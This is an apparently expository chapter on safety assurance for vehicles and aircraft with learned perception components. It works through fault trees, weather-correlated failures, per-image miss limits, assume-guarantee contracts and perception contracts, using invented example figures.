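|---|---|
| From the averages: 0.975% × 0.0975% | 0.95 |
| Fog: 5% × 10% × 1% | 5.00 |
| Clear weather: 95% × 0.5% × 0.05% | 0.24 |
| Fog and clear weather together | 5.24 |

The cut sets for the brake controller and the camera hardware add another 0.1 in 100,000. The vehicle's total is then 1.05 in 100,000 when calculated from the averages, well within the target of 2. Taking the weather into account raises the total to 5.34, so the design misses the target.

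Lowering the detector's average miss rate would not necessarily solve this. If the machine-learning team eliminated every miss in clear weather, the average would fall from 0.975% to 0.5%, but the vehicle's total would fall only from 5.3 to 5.1 in 100,000. Cutting the misses in fog from 10% to 3.3% would bring the total down to the target, so the safety engineer needs to give the team a limit on misses in fog. Alternatively, the makers could exclude fog from the operational design domain, since the total in clear weather is 0.35 in 100,000.

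The shared power supply in the previous section disabled both channels whenever it failed, but in fog both channels usually still work. The program can account for fog by evaluating the fault tree once for each weather condition and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs. It then has to assume only that the channels fail independently within each condition, but even that assumption may not hold. If half of the foggy encounters are in dense fog, where the channels fail 18% and 1.8% of the time, and half are in light fog, where they fail 2% and 0.2% of the time, their average failure rates in fog are still 10% and 1%. However, they now fail together in fog 8.2 times in 100,000 encounters instead of 5. A condition that affects only one channel, such as darkness for the camera, causes no such error.

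Bensalem and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms. They consider one error rate for the whole model sufficient if a perception component's failures are unrelated to those of other components. If the failures are correlated, they recommend statements about the error for the particular input. The averages in the first table are error rates for the whole model, so they are not sufficient when failures are correlated.

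### From a safety objective to a limit per image

Pai works in the opposite direction, deriving the network's permitted error rate from the system's permitted failure rate. His example is the aircraft system already described, which checks sets of 12 images for No Entry signs and warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. Because the pilots are still supposed to see the sign themselves, an earlier safety assessment rated a missing alert as a minor failure condition. Aviation guidance permits such failures up to once in 1,000 flight hours. The assessment's fault tree allotted the learned component 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Adjusting for an average of two signs per flight changed the limit to 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

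The number of images depends on how quickly the aircraft must stop. It taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second, and the camera must pick up the sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres before the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, so the camera must take the 12 images roughly a tenth of a second apart.

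Pai then reduces the component's behaviour to a simple model:

1. Each image of a sign produces either a hit or a miss.
2. The component confirms the sign if at least 6 of the 12 images are hits, so it fails if there are 7 or more misses.
3. Every image has the same probability of a miss, p, and the misses are independent of one another.

Under these conditions, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution, the same one that gives the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The probability of failing to confirm a sign is

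sum for i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the formula gives 0.5 in 10,000. The result is very sensitive to p. At 0.2, twice the required rate, the component would fail to confirm 39 signs in 10,000, nearly eighty times as many.

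Designers can also choose the confirmation threshold. The highest acceptable miss rate is between 17% and 18% of images with a threshold of five hits, but only between 8% and 9% with a threshold of seven. The earlier assessment chose five hits and a miss rate of up to 19%, which Pai considers poorly justified. By his formula, that combination would fail about 4 times in 10,000, twice the limit. A low threshold also makes it easier for a few false detections to trigger an alert, but Pai leaves false detections for later work and says his requirements are too optimistic without them.

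The limit on p sets limits on familiar machine-learning metrics. The network's false negative rate on the test set (the share of signs it misses) must be at most 0.1, so its recall must be at least 0.9. Its generalisation error, the expected error on new data, must be at most 0.124. Pai proves that for a yes-or-no detector this error equals the failure probability defined earlier, when each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0.

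Nobody can measure the generalisation error exactly, so Pai calculates how many test images would give a good enough estimate. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a sample is likely to stray from the true average:

number of images ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated difference and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 1 in 1,000. With these values, the formula requires 26,393 images. Halving the tolerance would quadruple that number. The images must be independent and representative of actual use, so 12 images of the same sign do not count as 12 independent samples. An engineer who counted only one image per approach would need more than 26,000 approaches.

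Another of his requirements is harder to interpret. It limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, the mean plus one standard deviation in the binomial model. If engineers applied this limit to every set, three misses out of 12 would violate it, although the component can confirm a sign even with six misses. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed the limit in about one set in nine.

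### What the binomial model assumes

Pai assumes that the camera works and is firmly mounted, that no data is lost or altered on the way to the cockpit, and that the image processing before the network adds nothing misleading. He also assumes that the network could not mistake anything nearby for a No Entry sign. His most important assumption is that misses are independent. Pai says this is false because the images are a sequence from one camera.

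If the network either detects a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, a miss rate of 0.1 means that the component fails to confirm 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit. A milder case also exceeds the limit. Suppose that 1 sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in 90% of images, and that the network misses the other signs in about 9.2% of images. The average miss rate is still 0.1, so the network meets its requirement. But the component fails to confirm nearly all the faded signs, or about 1 sign in 100 overall, which is 50 times the limit.

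Pai replies that he uses the binomial model only to set requirements, not to show that a component meets them. Engineers must verify the component with realistic, correlated image sequences. He also argues that the requirements are a tolerable minimum because random behaviour lies between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is consistently wrong.

The first reply is sound if the engineers verify the failure rate for whole taxi operations. Pai's list includes that requirement, and a network with the faded-sign problem would fail it. However, the component would have to complete about 15,000 independent approaches without failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than 2 times in 10,000. The second reply is less reassuring because the faded signs also produce behaviour between the two extremes, and that behaviour is far worse than the binomial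 model predicts. The limit of 0.1 per image is best treated as a target for the machine-learning team. Meeting it does not by itself show that the system is safe.

It is also debatable whether a fault tree should include an event for insufficient performance of the learned component. The recommended practice in aviation is to include only hardware failures as basic events with rates. Pai adds the event anyway and justifies its probability by the distribution of the inputs. That probability holds only while the distribution stays the same, so he recommends describing the operating conditions carefully and stating how long they should remain stable.

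### Faults that pass on with a probability

In the fault trees so far, a failure that reaches a component always passes through it. If no image arrives, for example, the detector sends no message. The effect of a blurred image is less predictable, because the detector may still find the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues allow for this by giving each connection a probability that a fault will pass along it. An ordinary fault tree is the special case in which all these probabilities are 1.

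The model is for a vehicle with two layers of software. The mission layer uses machine learning to find obstacles and lanes and to plan the route. The safety layer detects obstacles by applying a simple geometric algorithm to data from lidar, a laser sensor. Engineers can prove that this algorithm detects every obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. If the mission layer misses such an obstacle, the safety layer brakes. In an earlier design, called Perception Simplex, the safety layer had no information about lanes, so it sometimes stopped the vehicle for obstacles beside its path. In the new design, the safety layer receives lane positions from the learned lane detector. Safety standards normally prohibit this, because a fault in a learned component could spread to the layer meant to guard against such faults.

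To study the risk, Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a directed graph without loops. Each node is a function that is either faulty or not, and each arrow is a path that a fault can take. The probabilities are f1 for a fault passing from the lane detector to the planner, f2 for one passing from the learned obstacle detector to the planner, and f3 for one passing from the lane detector to the safety layer. The table shows how likely the planner is to receive a fault:

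| Faulty functions | Machine learning alone | Earlier design | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detector only | f1 | f1 | f1 |
| Obstacle detector only | f2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | f1 + f2 − f1f2 | f1 | f1 + f2f3 − f1f2f3 |

Like the earlier design, the new one guarantees that a fault in the obstacle detector alone never reaches the planner. If both functions are faulty, the new design is riskier. The planner is then unaffected only if the lane fault does not reach it directly (probability 1 − f1) and the missed obstacle does not get past a misled safety layer (probability 1 − f2f3). With invented values of 0.2 for f1, 0.5 for f2 and 0.4 for f3, the last row of the table becomes 0.6, 0.2 and 0.36.

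A function's position in the graph determines whether the safety layer may use it. Bansal and colleagues allow the lane detector because no path connects it to the obstacle detector in either direction. They prohibit functions that feed the obstacle detector, such as image preprocessing, because one fault could then disable both the detector and the safety layer. They also prohibit functions that come after the detector, because these would create a loop that the model cannot handle.

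This definition of independence concerns the wiring, so components that meet it can still fail together in fog. The lane detector and the obstacle detector use the same sensor data, and in the group's experiments both belong to the same network. If fog makes both faulty, the last row of the table applies much more often than their separate fault rates would suggest. The model does not include the probability of each row, so a safety engineer would have to estimate it for each operating condition before calculating a total for the vehicle. Bansal and colleagues assume correct lane detection, as they do working brakes, and say that a faulty lane detector is dangerous whatever the safety layer does. This assumption is reasonable for their proof, but it means the proof does not cover simultaneous failures.

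The simulations test the braking behaviour and do not estimate f1, f2 or f3. When an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane was missed, the learned system without a safety layer crashed in all 10 runs, and neither design with a safety layer crashed. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the earlier design completed the route in 1 of 10 runs and the new design in 7. All obstacles stood still and all sensors worked, so the results show the benefit of lane information under favourable conditions.

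### Updating the risk while the vehicle drives

The fog calculation uses a fixed share of foggy encounters, but a vehicle on the road can often measure whether there is fog. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses such measurements to update the confidence in a learned obstacle detector, with a self-parking car as the example.

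The first step is a conventional hazard analysis. A fault tree shows the events that lead to the hazard "failure to adequately detect object" and the events that follow it, and operating conditions are attached to the basic events. Detection depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun, the car's speed and the shape of the road, while braking depends on the road surface and speed. Each condition has measurable ranges. Fog, for example, has five classes, from visibility of at least 1,610 metres down to less than 60 metres.

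They then convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node is an uncertain quantity with a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Each event becomes a node, and the AND and OR gates become tables. Unlike a classic fault tree, the graph can also contain causes that make an event more likely without making it certain. In the invented vehicle's network, fog would be a parent of both the detector's misses and the radar's failures. When the vehicle measures fog, the probability that both fail rises to 1 in 1,000. Evidence of a failure also changes the probability of its causes. If the only evidence is that the detector has missed an obstacle, the probability of fog rises from 5% to 51%, and the probability that the radar fails too rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 186.

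Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance add other sources of doubt to the graph: the share of the data that shows relevant scenarios, the adequacy of the tests, and the network's uncertainty. They estimate the network's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs differ. Together, these sources produce a confidence value that changes with the weather, lighting and speed.

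Experts supply most of the initial probability tables, which simulation data can later refine. The demonstration runs in a driving simulator and displays a confidence value, but Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do not compare that value with the detector's actual errors, so it is unknown whether a confidence of 90% means the detector is right 90% of the time. Automatic refinement also seems to call for caution. A program learned from simulation data which conditions belong in the operational design domain, and two of its printed rules contradict each other. At 60 km/h with little rain, one rule places the car outside the domain and the next places it inside. The causal structure is the more useful part of the work, because it shows engineers which conditions need separate error rates.

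### Can anyone trust an error probability outside the test conditions?

All these methods need error probabilities, and a critic could object that a learned component has no trustworthy error probability outside the distribution of its test data. A network that misses 1 obstacle in 100 during tests could miss every obstacle in a dust storm. Engineers also cannot assume that the network's performance will decline gradually. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a single pixel drastically changed a network's output.

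This criticism of single averages is correct. Bensalem and colleagues include the operational profile, the probability of each input in use, in their definition of generalisation error, so an error rate has no definite meaning without a profile. Engineers can partly answer the objection by measuring a separate rate for each condition and weighting the rates by how often each condition occurs in a new environment. With the invented figures, the vehicle fails to meet its target where 5% of encounters are foggy. Where 1% are foggy, its total rate is 1.35 in 100,000, which is acceptable, and it can meet the target with up to about 1.7% foggy encounters. All three calculations use the same test data. However, this method works only for conditions that somebody has identified and tested.

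For untested conditions, engineers can assume that the detector misses every obstacle. Suppose they have improved the vehicle so that its total failure rate is 1 in 100,000 encounters under tested conditions, leaving an allowance of another 1 in 100,000 for untested ones. If the radar fails in 1% of encounters under untested conditions, those conditions can make up at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. The engineers no longer need the detector's error rate in a dust storm, but they still need to know how often untested conditions occur and how the radar performs in them.

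Bensalem and colleagues propose a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input while the network operates. The monitor records features from inside the network for many known examples, groups similar ones, and draws a box around each group. It accepts the network's answer if a new input falls in a box of correct decisions and rejects it if the input falls in a box of wrong ones. The examples in each box can be used to calculate a statistical limit on the error rate there. For instance, 300 independent examples without an error would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A second calculation estimates how often future inputs will fall in any of the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two results to future work. They also acknowledge that a monitor that rejected every input would make the system safe but useless.

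The monitor does not remove the objection completely, because both calculations assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. It is still useful in practice, because the vehicle can slow down when an input falls outside all the boxes, even if nobody knows how likely an error is. The safety layer in Bansal and colleagues' design avoids the problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on the learned detector's error rate, but the guarantee assumes working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane positions.

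Bensalem and colleagues distinguish a binary view of safety, in which engineers find the exact boundary of safe operation and stay inside it, from a probabilistic view based on observed frequencies. They favour the probabilistic view for complex systems with learned components because they think the boundary is too hard to determine. The fog example suggests that engineers need both probabilities to calculate the risk under tested conditions and a boundary to know where those probabilities stop applying.

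## How does one stakeholder's constraint become another's requirement?

The safety engineer who finds that fog makes the vehicle exceed its target needs the machine-learning team to retrain the detector, but that team works with images and scores instead of fault trees. The engineer therefore has to pass on a limit and the conditions it depends on in a form that other specialists can translate and check. Contracts are a well-developed way to do this.

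### What a contract contains

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A holds the assumptions about a component's surroundings and G holds the guarantees. Both are sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of a component's inputs and outputs, such as every message with its time of arrival. The component M is also a set, containing all the behaviours it can produce. M meets the contract if every behaviour of M that lies in A also lies in G:

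M ∩ A ⊆ G

The contract for the invented vehicle's brake controller, again with invented figures, assumes that every obstacle message lasts at least 20 milliseconds and guarantees a brake command within 0.1 seconds. A controller that ignores a 5-millisecond message still meets the contract, because a message that short violates the assumption A. If an assumption never holds, every component meets the contract, even one that does nothing, so reviewers have to ask whether A resembles real driving.

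Behaviours outside A make no difference to the check, so theorists usually add them all to G. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) calls the result the saturated form. The same components meet it, and it makes contracts easy to compare. For saturated contracts, (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if

A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

The second contract then requires no more from the surroundings and guarantees at least as much, so any component that meets it also meets the first. For example, a controller that handles 10-millisecond messages and brakes within 0.08 seconds can replace the original. One that brakes within 0.05 seconds but needs 50-millisecond messages is not a valid replacement, because it might fail to respond to a shorter message that the original would have acted on.

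### From the parts to the whole

Suppose the vehicle's own contract assumes an obstacle within 60 metres and guarantees a brake command within 0.5 seconds. The detector's contract has the same assumption and guarantees a message within 0.3 seconds that lasts at least 30 milliseconds. An engineer makes two checks:

- Each component's assumptions must follow from the vehicle's assumptions and the other components' guarantees. The controller needs 20 milliseconds and gets 30.
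- The guarantees together must imply the vehicle's guarantee. Here 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 seconds, which is within 0.5.

Two teams can now build the detector and the controller separately. In the theory, the engineer first composes the two saturated contracts into one:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)

The last part of A covers the assumptions that one component meets for the other. A 5-millisecond message would break both the controller's assumption and the detector's guarantee, so nothing outside the two components has to prevent it. The composition is the strongest contract that the assembled system is certain to meet, and the two checks establish that this contract refines the vehicle's contract.

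Engineers can also work backwards. If the vehicle has 0.5 seconds in total and the controller needs 0.1, the detector has 0.4. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, call this operation the quotient. It derives the missing part's contract from the system's contract and the contracts of the existing parts. The exact formulas soon become too long to read, so their tool, Pacti, simplifies each result until it mentions only the component's own inputs and outputs. The tool may loosen a composed contract, because the system still meets the looser one. It may also tighten a quotient, because the system still meets its contract when the missing part is held to a stricter one.

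Pacti cannot compose some contracts whose assumptions form a loop. For example, braking tips the car forward and lowers the camera's view. If the detector's contract assumes a level camera and the controller's assumes a steady message from the detector, each assumption depends on the other component's output, and Pacti returns an error.

### Deriving the detector's limit

The detector's limit in fog is also a quotient, with probabilities in place of seconds. Let m be the share of foggy encounters in which the detector misses the obstacle, and keep all the other figures from the fog calculation:

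| Contribution | Failures per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Controller fails | 0.1 |
| Camera hardware and radar both fail | 0.001 |
| Detector and radar both fail in clear weather | 0.24 |
| Detector and radar both fail in fog: 5% × m × 1% | 50 × m |

The total must not exceed 2, so 50 × m can be at most about 1.66 and m at most 0.033. The detector can therefore miss at most 3.3% of obstacles in fog, compared with the 10% it misses now.

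The safety engineer could instead exclude fog from the operational design domain, which lowers the total to 0.35 in 100,000 with the existing detector. In contract terms, this strengthens the vehicle's assumption instead of the detector's guarantee. The restricted vehicle no longer refines the original contract, so a customer who must drive in fog cannot accept it as a replacement.

### From the safety engineer to the architect

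The safety engineer translates a line in a probability budget into a property of one component. In rough form, the full contract assumes that at most 5% of encounters are foggy, that the radar fails in at most 1% of those, and that the two channels fail independently within fog. It guarantees at most 3.3% misses in fog and 0.5% in clear weather.

The assumptions are the easiest thing to lose at this step, because a requirements table has room for "3.3%" but not for them. If half of the fog is dense and half light, in the proportions used earlier, the channels fail together 1.64 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the limit drops from 3.3% to 2.0%. An architect who received only the percentage would have no reason to revise it. The same architect might buy a cheaper radar that fails in 2% of foggy encounters, which would halve the detector's limit without the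 detector team knowing.

### From the architect to the machine-learning engineer

The architect's requirement is about encounters, but the machine-learning engineer needs one about images. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, provides a process for translating one into the other. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages: scope, machine-learning requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the engineers add to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe in a given context. SMIRK's developers used AMLAS.

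Their worked example is a car that must obey stop signs. The safety engineers first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing by the number of signs along the way gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. As in Pai's aircraft example, the frame rate, decision logic, speed and braking then determine how many frames must contain a detection and how far away detection must begin. The illustrative result is three safety requirements:

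- The detector finds a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

None of these mentions a neural network. In the second stage, the team replaces them with a requirement it can train for, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and the position of the box drawn around the sign. Another requirement is to reach the same score across grades of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

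The combined score is convenient, but it does not enforce the first safety requirement. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the first requirement permits. Paterson and colleagues ask the team to show that the threshold secures all three safety requirements, either through expert review or by simulating a system that only just complies. A reviewer who tried this case would have to reject the 0.90 threshold or, better, ask for a separate limit on misses.

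The meaning of "fog" also changes. It starts as four grades, from none to high. During verification it becomes a number in a mathematical model that adds fog to an image. In an illustrative plot, the score drops below 0.90 once that number exceeds 0.5, so the plot supports the safety requirement only if someone shows that real fog on the vehicle's roads stays below 0.5. The invented vehicle's fog figures might come from weather stations that report visibility in metres, in which case the teams would have to relate those measurements to the model's number.

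The requirement then becomes a requirement on data. In the example, the team wants images for every viable combination of the six conditions, which have 1,728 combinations including impossible ones. The images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. It also has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. If synthetic rain is easier to see through than real rain, the detector can satisfy every written requirement and still not perform well enough in real heavy rain.

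### From the machine-learning engineer to the implementer

The implementer receives a trained network and has to run it on the vehicle's processor. In the AMLAS example, that processor needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's weights with fewer digits. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification on the device itself and log deployment assumptions, such as the sensor type and software versions.

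A small change can matter because the safety engineer's budget has no reserve. If compression raised the invented detector's misses in fog from 3.2% to 3.6%, the vehicle's total would rise from 1.94 to 2.14 in 100,000. An implementer told only to keep the outputs "close" to the original would see nothing wrong. The safety engineer could prevent this by reserving part of the 3.3% allowance for the implementer, for example by asking the training team for 2.8%.

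### When the detector team reaches only 6%

Suppose the team collects more foggy images and retrains, but cannot get the rate below 6%. The detector then does not meet the contract, and the vehicle's total is 3.3 in 100,000. The team now has to report the 6% back to the safety engineer, and the conditions under which it was measured can again be left out. The team measured it on images that its labellers had marked as foggy. If most of those images show light fog, the safety engineer will use the figure in a calculation about heavier fog.

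With a sound figure of 6%, someone else has to take on the rest of the obligation:

| Change, with the detector at 6% in fog | Who has to deliver it | Total per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.3 |
| Radar fails in at most 0.55% of foggy encounters, instead of 1% | Radar supplier | 2.0 |
| Fog in at most 2.7% of encounters, instead of 5% | Whoever decides where the vehicle is sold | 2.0 |
| No driving in fog | Driver, or a device that recognises fog | 0.35 |

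The makers might also slow the vehicle down in fog, which gives the detector more images of each obstacle, but the team would need new tests to learn how much that helps. Whichever option the makers choose, the engineers have to repeat both checks on the whole set of contracts.

### Several viewpoints on one component

The detector now has several contracts, written by people with different concerns. Incer and colleagues distinguish two ways to combine them. Conjunction suits contracts that need not apply at the same time, such as one for fog and one for clear weather. The combined contract covers both conditions, with the matching guarantee in each. Merging suits viewpoints that must hold at the same time. If the accuracy contract assumes a clean lens and the timing contract assumes a cool processor, the merged contract assumes both and guarantees both accuracy and speed. *Leveraging Compositional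 Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (2023) uses conjunction to analyse one system from different views.

Viewpoints are consistent if some component can satisfy all of them. Suppose the safety engineer requires braking whenever either channel reports an obstacle, and a comfort engineer, worried about ghost braking, forbids braking unless both do. If only the radar reports an obstacle, no behaviour satisfies both guarantees. A program can find this contradiction before anyone builds a controller, and the engineers can then negotiate and perhaps settle on gentle braking when only one channel reports an obstacle.

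*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines the conjunction of two contracts as the most abstract contract that refines both. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes that this contract need not exist in its setting, which covers many control systems. Engineers can always find some contract that refines both, but it may be stricter than necessary.

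Other conflicts can't be found by comparing the contracts. "At most 3.3% misses in fog" and "an answer within 0.4 seconds" do not contradict each other, but the only networks good enough for fog may be too slow. The teams discover this only by training and timing networks. The check also requires both contracts to use terms in the same way. If "obstacle reported" means a detection in one image in the first contract and a detection confirmed over a sequence of images in the second, a program will treat the two as the same event and may wrongly find the contracts compatible.

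### Checking contracts on an architecture

AGREE (Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment), developed by Collins Aerospace, checks contracts on an AADL architecture. An engineer writes each component's contract as a set of assumptions and guarantees. AGREE translates the contracts and the connections between components into logical formulas, then checks at each level whether the contracts of the parts imply the contract of the whole. If the detector's messages could last only 15 milliseconds, AGREE would return a counterexample, a sequence of steps ending in a violation of the controller's assumption. Because AGREE works level by level, it does not have to analyse the whole system in full detail at once.

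According to Incer and colleagues, AGREE uses past-time linear temporal logic, whose formulas refer to the present and earlier steps. An engineer can therefore write that a brake command is present if an obstacle message has lasted for the previous two steps. Smith, Peroutka and Edman (2020), in *Compositional Formal Analysis Based on Conventional Engineering Models*, point out that the tool cannot reason about unlimited time, which rules out guarantees such as "the vehicle eventually brakes". This hardly matters for braking, since a useful guarantee has a deadline. A more serious limit is that users have to write every assumption and guarantee themselves. A miss rate also does not fit this logic naturally. An engineer could enter 3.3% and have a tool check the arithmetic of the budget, but the check would not show whether the detector achieves that rate.

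Smith and colleagues use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 to show why teams should exchange such statements. Investigators believe the lander crashed because of how the sensors on its legs behaved. The leg engineers knew about this behaviour, but the software engineers did not. A contract would have helped only if the leg engineers had realised that they should include the behaviour in it.

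Their own method, SLICED, reduces how much engineers have to write by starting from models they already have in AADL, SysML or the simulation tool Simulink. SLICED assigns each block to an archetype, such as a battery or a relay. Each archetype has a small state machine with only the states that affect other components. A battery, for example, is nominal, dead or under repair. SLICED connects the state machines in the same way as the blocks. A model checker then searches for a path to an error, and engineers replay that path in the original simulation.

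In a trial on NASA's model of an electrical power testbed, 16 actuators with three states each would have produced 43 million combinations. Each bank of actuators communicates with the batteries and relays through a single connection, so the program could merge many of those states. The Simulink model had no labels for its archetypes, so Smith and colleagues had to infer them from naming conventions.

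They accept that the translation loses detail. They claim that any error found in the abstract model can be reproduced in the detailed one, but acknowledge that the search may miss other errors. This suits a search for faults, but a safety proof needs the opposite relation, in which the abstract model includes everything the real component might do. Learned components add a further difficulty because an archetype with the states "working" and "failed" cannot represent a detector that is working but misses an obstacle in fog.

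### Perception contracts

Perception contracts do include everything the component might do, at least by definition. They bound the error of a vision component in physical quantities such as metres. Let x be the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, e the environmental conditions, and h(x, e) the component's estimate. A perception contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of possible estimates, and it must satisfy two conditions:

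1. Conformance: for every relevant state and condition, the estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: the system stays safe if the controller receives any estimate from M(x).

If both conditions hold, the real system is safe, and the engineers have proved this without analysing the network's millions of weights. Widening M makes one condition easier to meet and the other harder. The network would easily conform to a very wide M, but no controller could keep the system safe under every behaviour that M allows.

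A control requirement can set a limit on vision errors. For example, the invented vehicle travels at 15 metres per second and slows by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. Its controller brakes when the estimated distance falls to 30 metres, so the vehicle can stop in time if the estimate exceeds the true distance by no more than one third. With an overestimate of 20%, braking starts at 25 metres, which is enough. If fog increases the error to 50%, braking starts at 20 metres and the vehicle hits the obstacle, unless it has already slowed to 13 metres per second, from which it can stop in 17 metres. Engineers can trade vision errors against speed because both are in physical units. If the vision system misses the obstacle completely, there is no estimate to bound, so the vehicle still needs the limit of 3.3%.

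In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues apply the idea to an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 metres out on a 3-degree slope, and to a drone that flies through gates. They can run the vision software but not analyse it, so they learn M from labelled samples. One regression finds the typical estimate for each state, and another finds a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the samples. They choose the number of samples with Hoeffding's inequality, as Pai does for his test images. To limit the chance that the measured share exceeds the true share by more than 0.01 to 1 in 1,000, they need about 34,500 samples.

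If the learned contract is too wide to prove safety, their algorithm narrows the range of starting states or environmental conditions and learns a new contract. Under certain assumptions, it ends with either a provable contract or a counterexample. It identified a sun low on the horizon as one of the dangerous conditions. Like excluding fog, this restricts the operational design domain to one in which the requirement is provable, but the algorithm finds the restriction automatically. People still have to decide whether an aircraft that avoids a low sun is useful.

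### "Pedestrian" has no complete definition

A critic could object that this works for quantities measured in milliseconds and metres, but the detector's real task is to find pedestrians. Nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian, and even the everyday concept is unclear in some cases, such as a child in a cardboard costume or a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van.

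Bensalem and colleagues review attempts to write such requirements in temporal logic, which differ on this point. One requirement, for an unmanned aircraft, compares the distance to an intruder with 250, which assumes that the aircraft always knows that distance. Another uses a predicate, pedestrian(x), that is true when x really is a pedestrian. This is what the safety engineer wants, but it leaves the definition open. A third refers to the detector's outputs, for example that object 1 in this frame has the class "car", a probability of 0.9 and a particular bounding box. A program can check statements of the third kind during a drive. But if the requirement is only that an object keeps its class from one image to the next, a network that labels a woman "lamp post" in every image satisfies it.

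Engineers can avoid categories wherever safety does not depend on them. The vehicle has to brake for any solid object in its path, and engineers can define such an object by its height and position, as they did for the lidar safety layer described earlier. Perception contracts need only distances and angles. Categories remain necessary when the vehicle must predict movement, because a person at the kerb may step into the road and a lamp post will not. In those cases the labelling rules define the category. The AMLAS example requires each box to contain the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it, as well as trained labellers and random checks. Such rules don't settle every case, but two teams can compare theirs and discover that they meant different things.

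### Guarantees that hold with a probability

Logical guarantees can be combined without further information. If the detector always sends a message and the controller always brakes on a message, the vehicle always brakes. If each guarantee holds in 99% of encounters, the vehicle brakes in at least 98%, because in the worst case the two kinds of failure never coincide and their rates add up to 2%. This bound holds regardless of how the failures are related, but it applies only where every component has to work.

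The camera channel and the radar back each other up, so the safety engineer needs the probability that both fail, which their separate failure rates do not determine. If the failure rate is limited to 3.3% for the detector and 1% for the radar, both could fail in as many as 1% of foggy encounters, or 50 in 100,000 encounters overall. That is 25 times the target for the whole vehicle.

A probabilistic contract, which guarantees a limit on a probability, can close this gap by limiting the detector's miss rate to 3.3% in foggy encounters where the radar has failed. Multiplying 5%, 1% and 3.3% is then exact without assuming independence. However, this conditional limit takes more testing to support. About 90 independent encounters without a miss would support a limit of 3.3% with 95% confidence. Any 90 foggy encounters will do for an unconditional limit, but the conditional limit needs 90 in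 which the radar has failed. Collecting those takes about 9,000 foggy encounters unless the testers know how to reproduce the conditions that make the radar fail.

Test results bring a second probability. Bensalem and colleagues write a statistical guarantee for a property φ as

P(err(φ) ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where ε limits the error and δ is the chance that the limit itself is wrong. Both quantities accumulate. If ten components each have a δ of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can reach 1 in 100. Perception contracts meet the same difficulty when engineers learn them from data. If each estimate has a 99% chance of lying in M(x) and the errors are independent, all of 100 successive estimates lie inside only 37% of the time, whereas the proof needs every one of them.

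Bensalem and colleagues outline a formal method for carrying such guarantees from component to system, but they do not work out its rules. Li and colleagues describe a related approach by Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and others, who use a probabilistic model to derive the weakest sufficient assumptions about a vision component from the system's requirement. The derivation does not involve the actual network, so, like a quotient, it gives the obligation but leaves open whether any network fulfils it. For the braking vehicle, conditional limits seem the most practical choice because they require evidence exactly where redundancy depends on it.

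### When an assumption is false on the road

A contract does not specify what happens outside A, and vehicles do leave A. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) reverse a perception contract so that it works while the vehicle is driving. A Bayesian neural network takes an estimate and produces a set of states that might have caused it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. Miao et al. prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the set always contains the true state.

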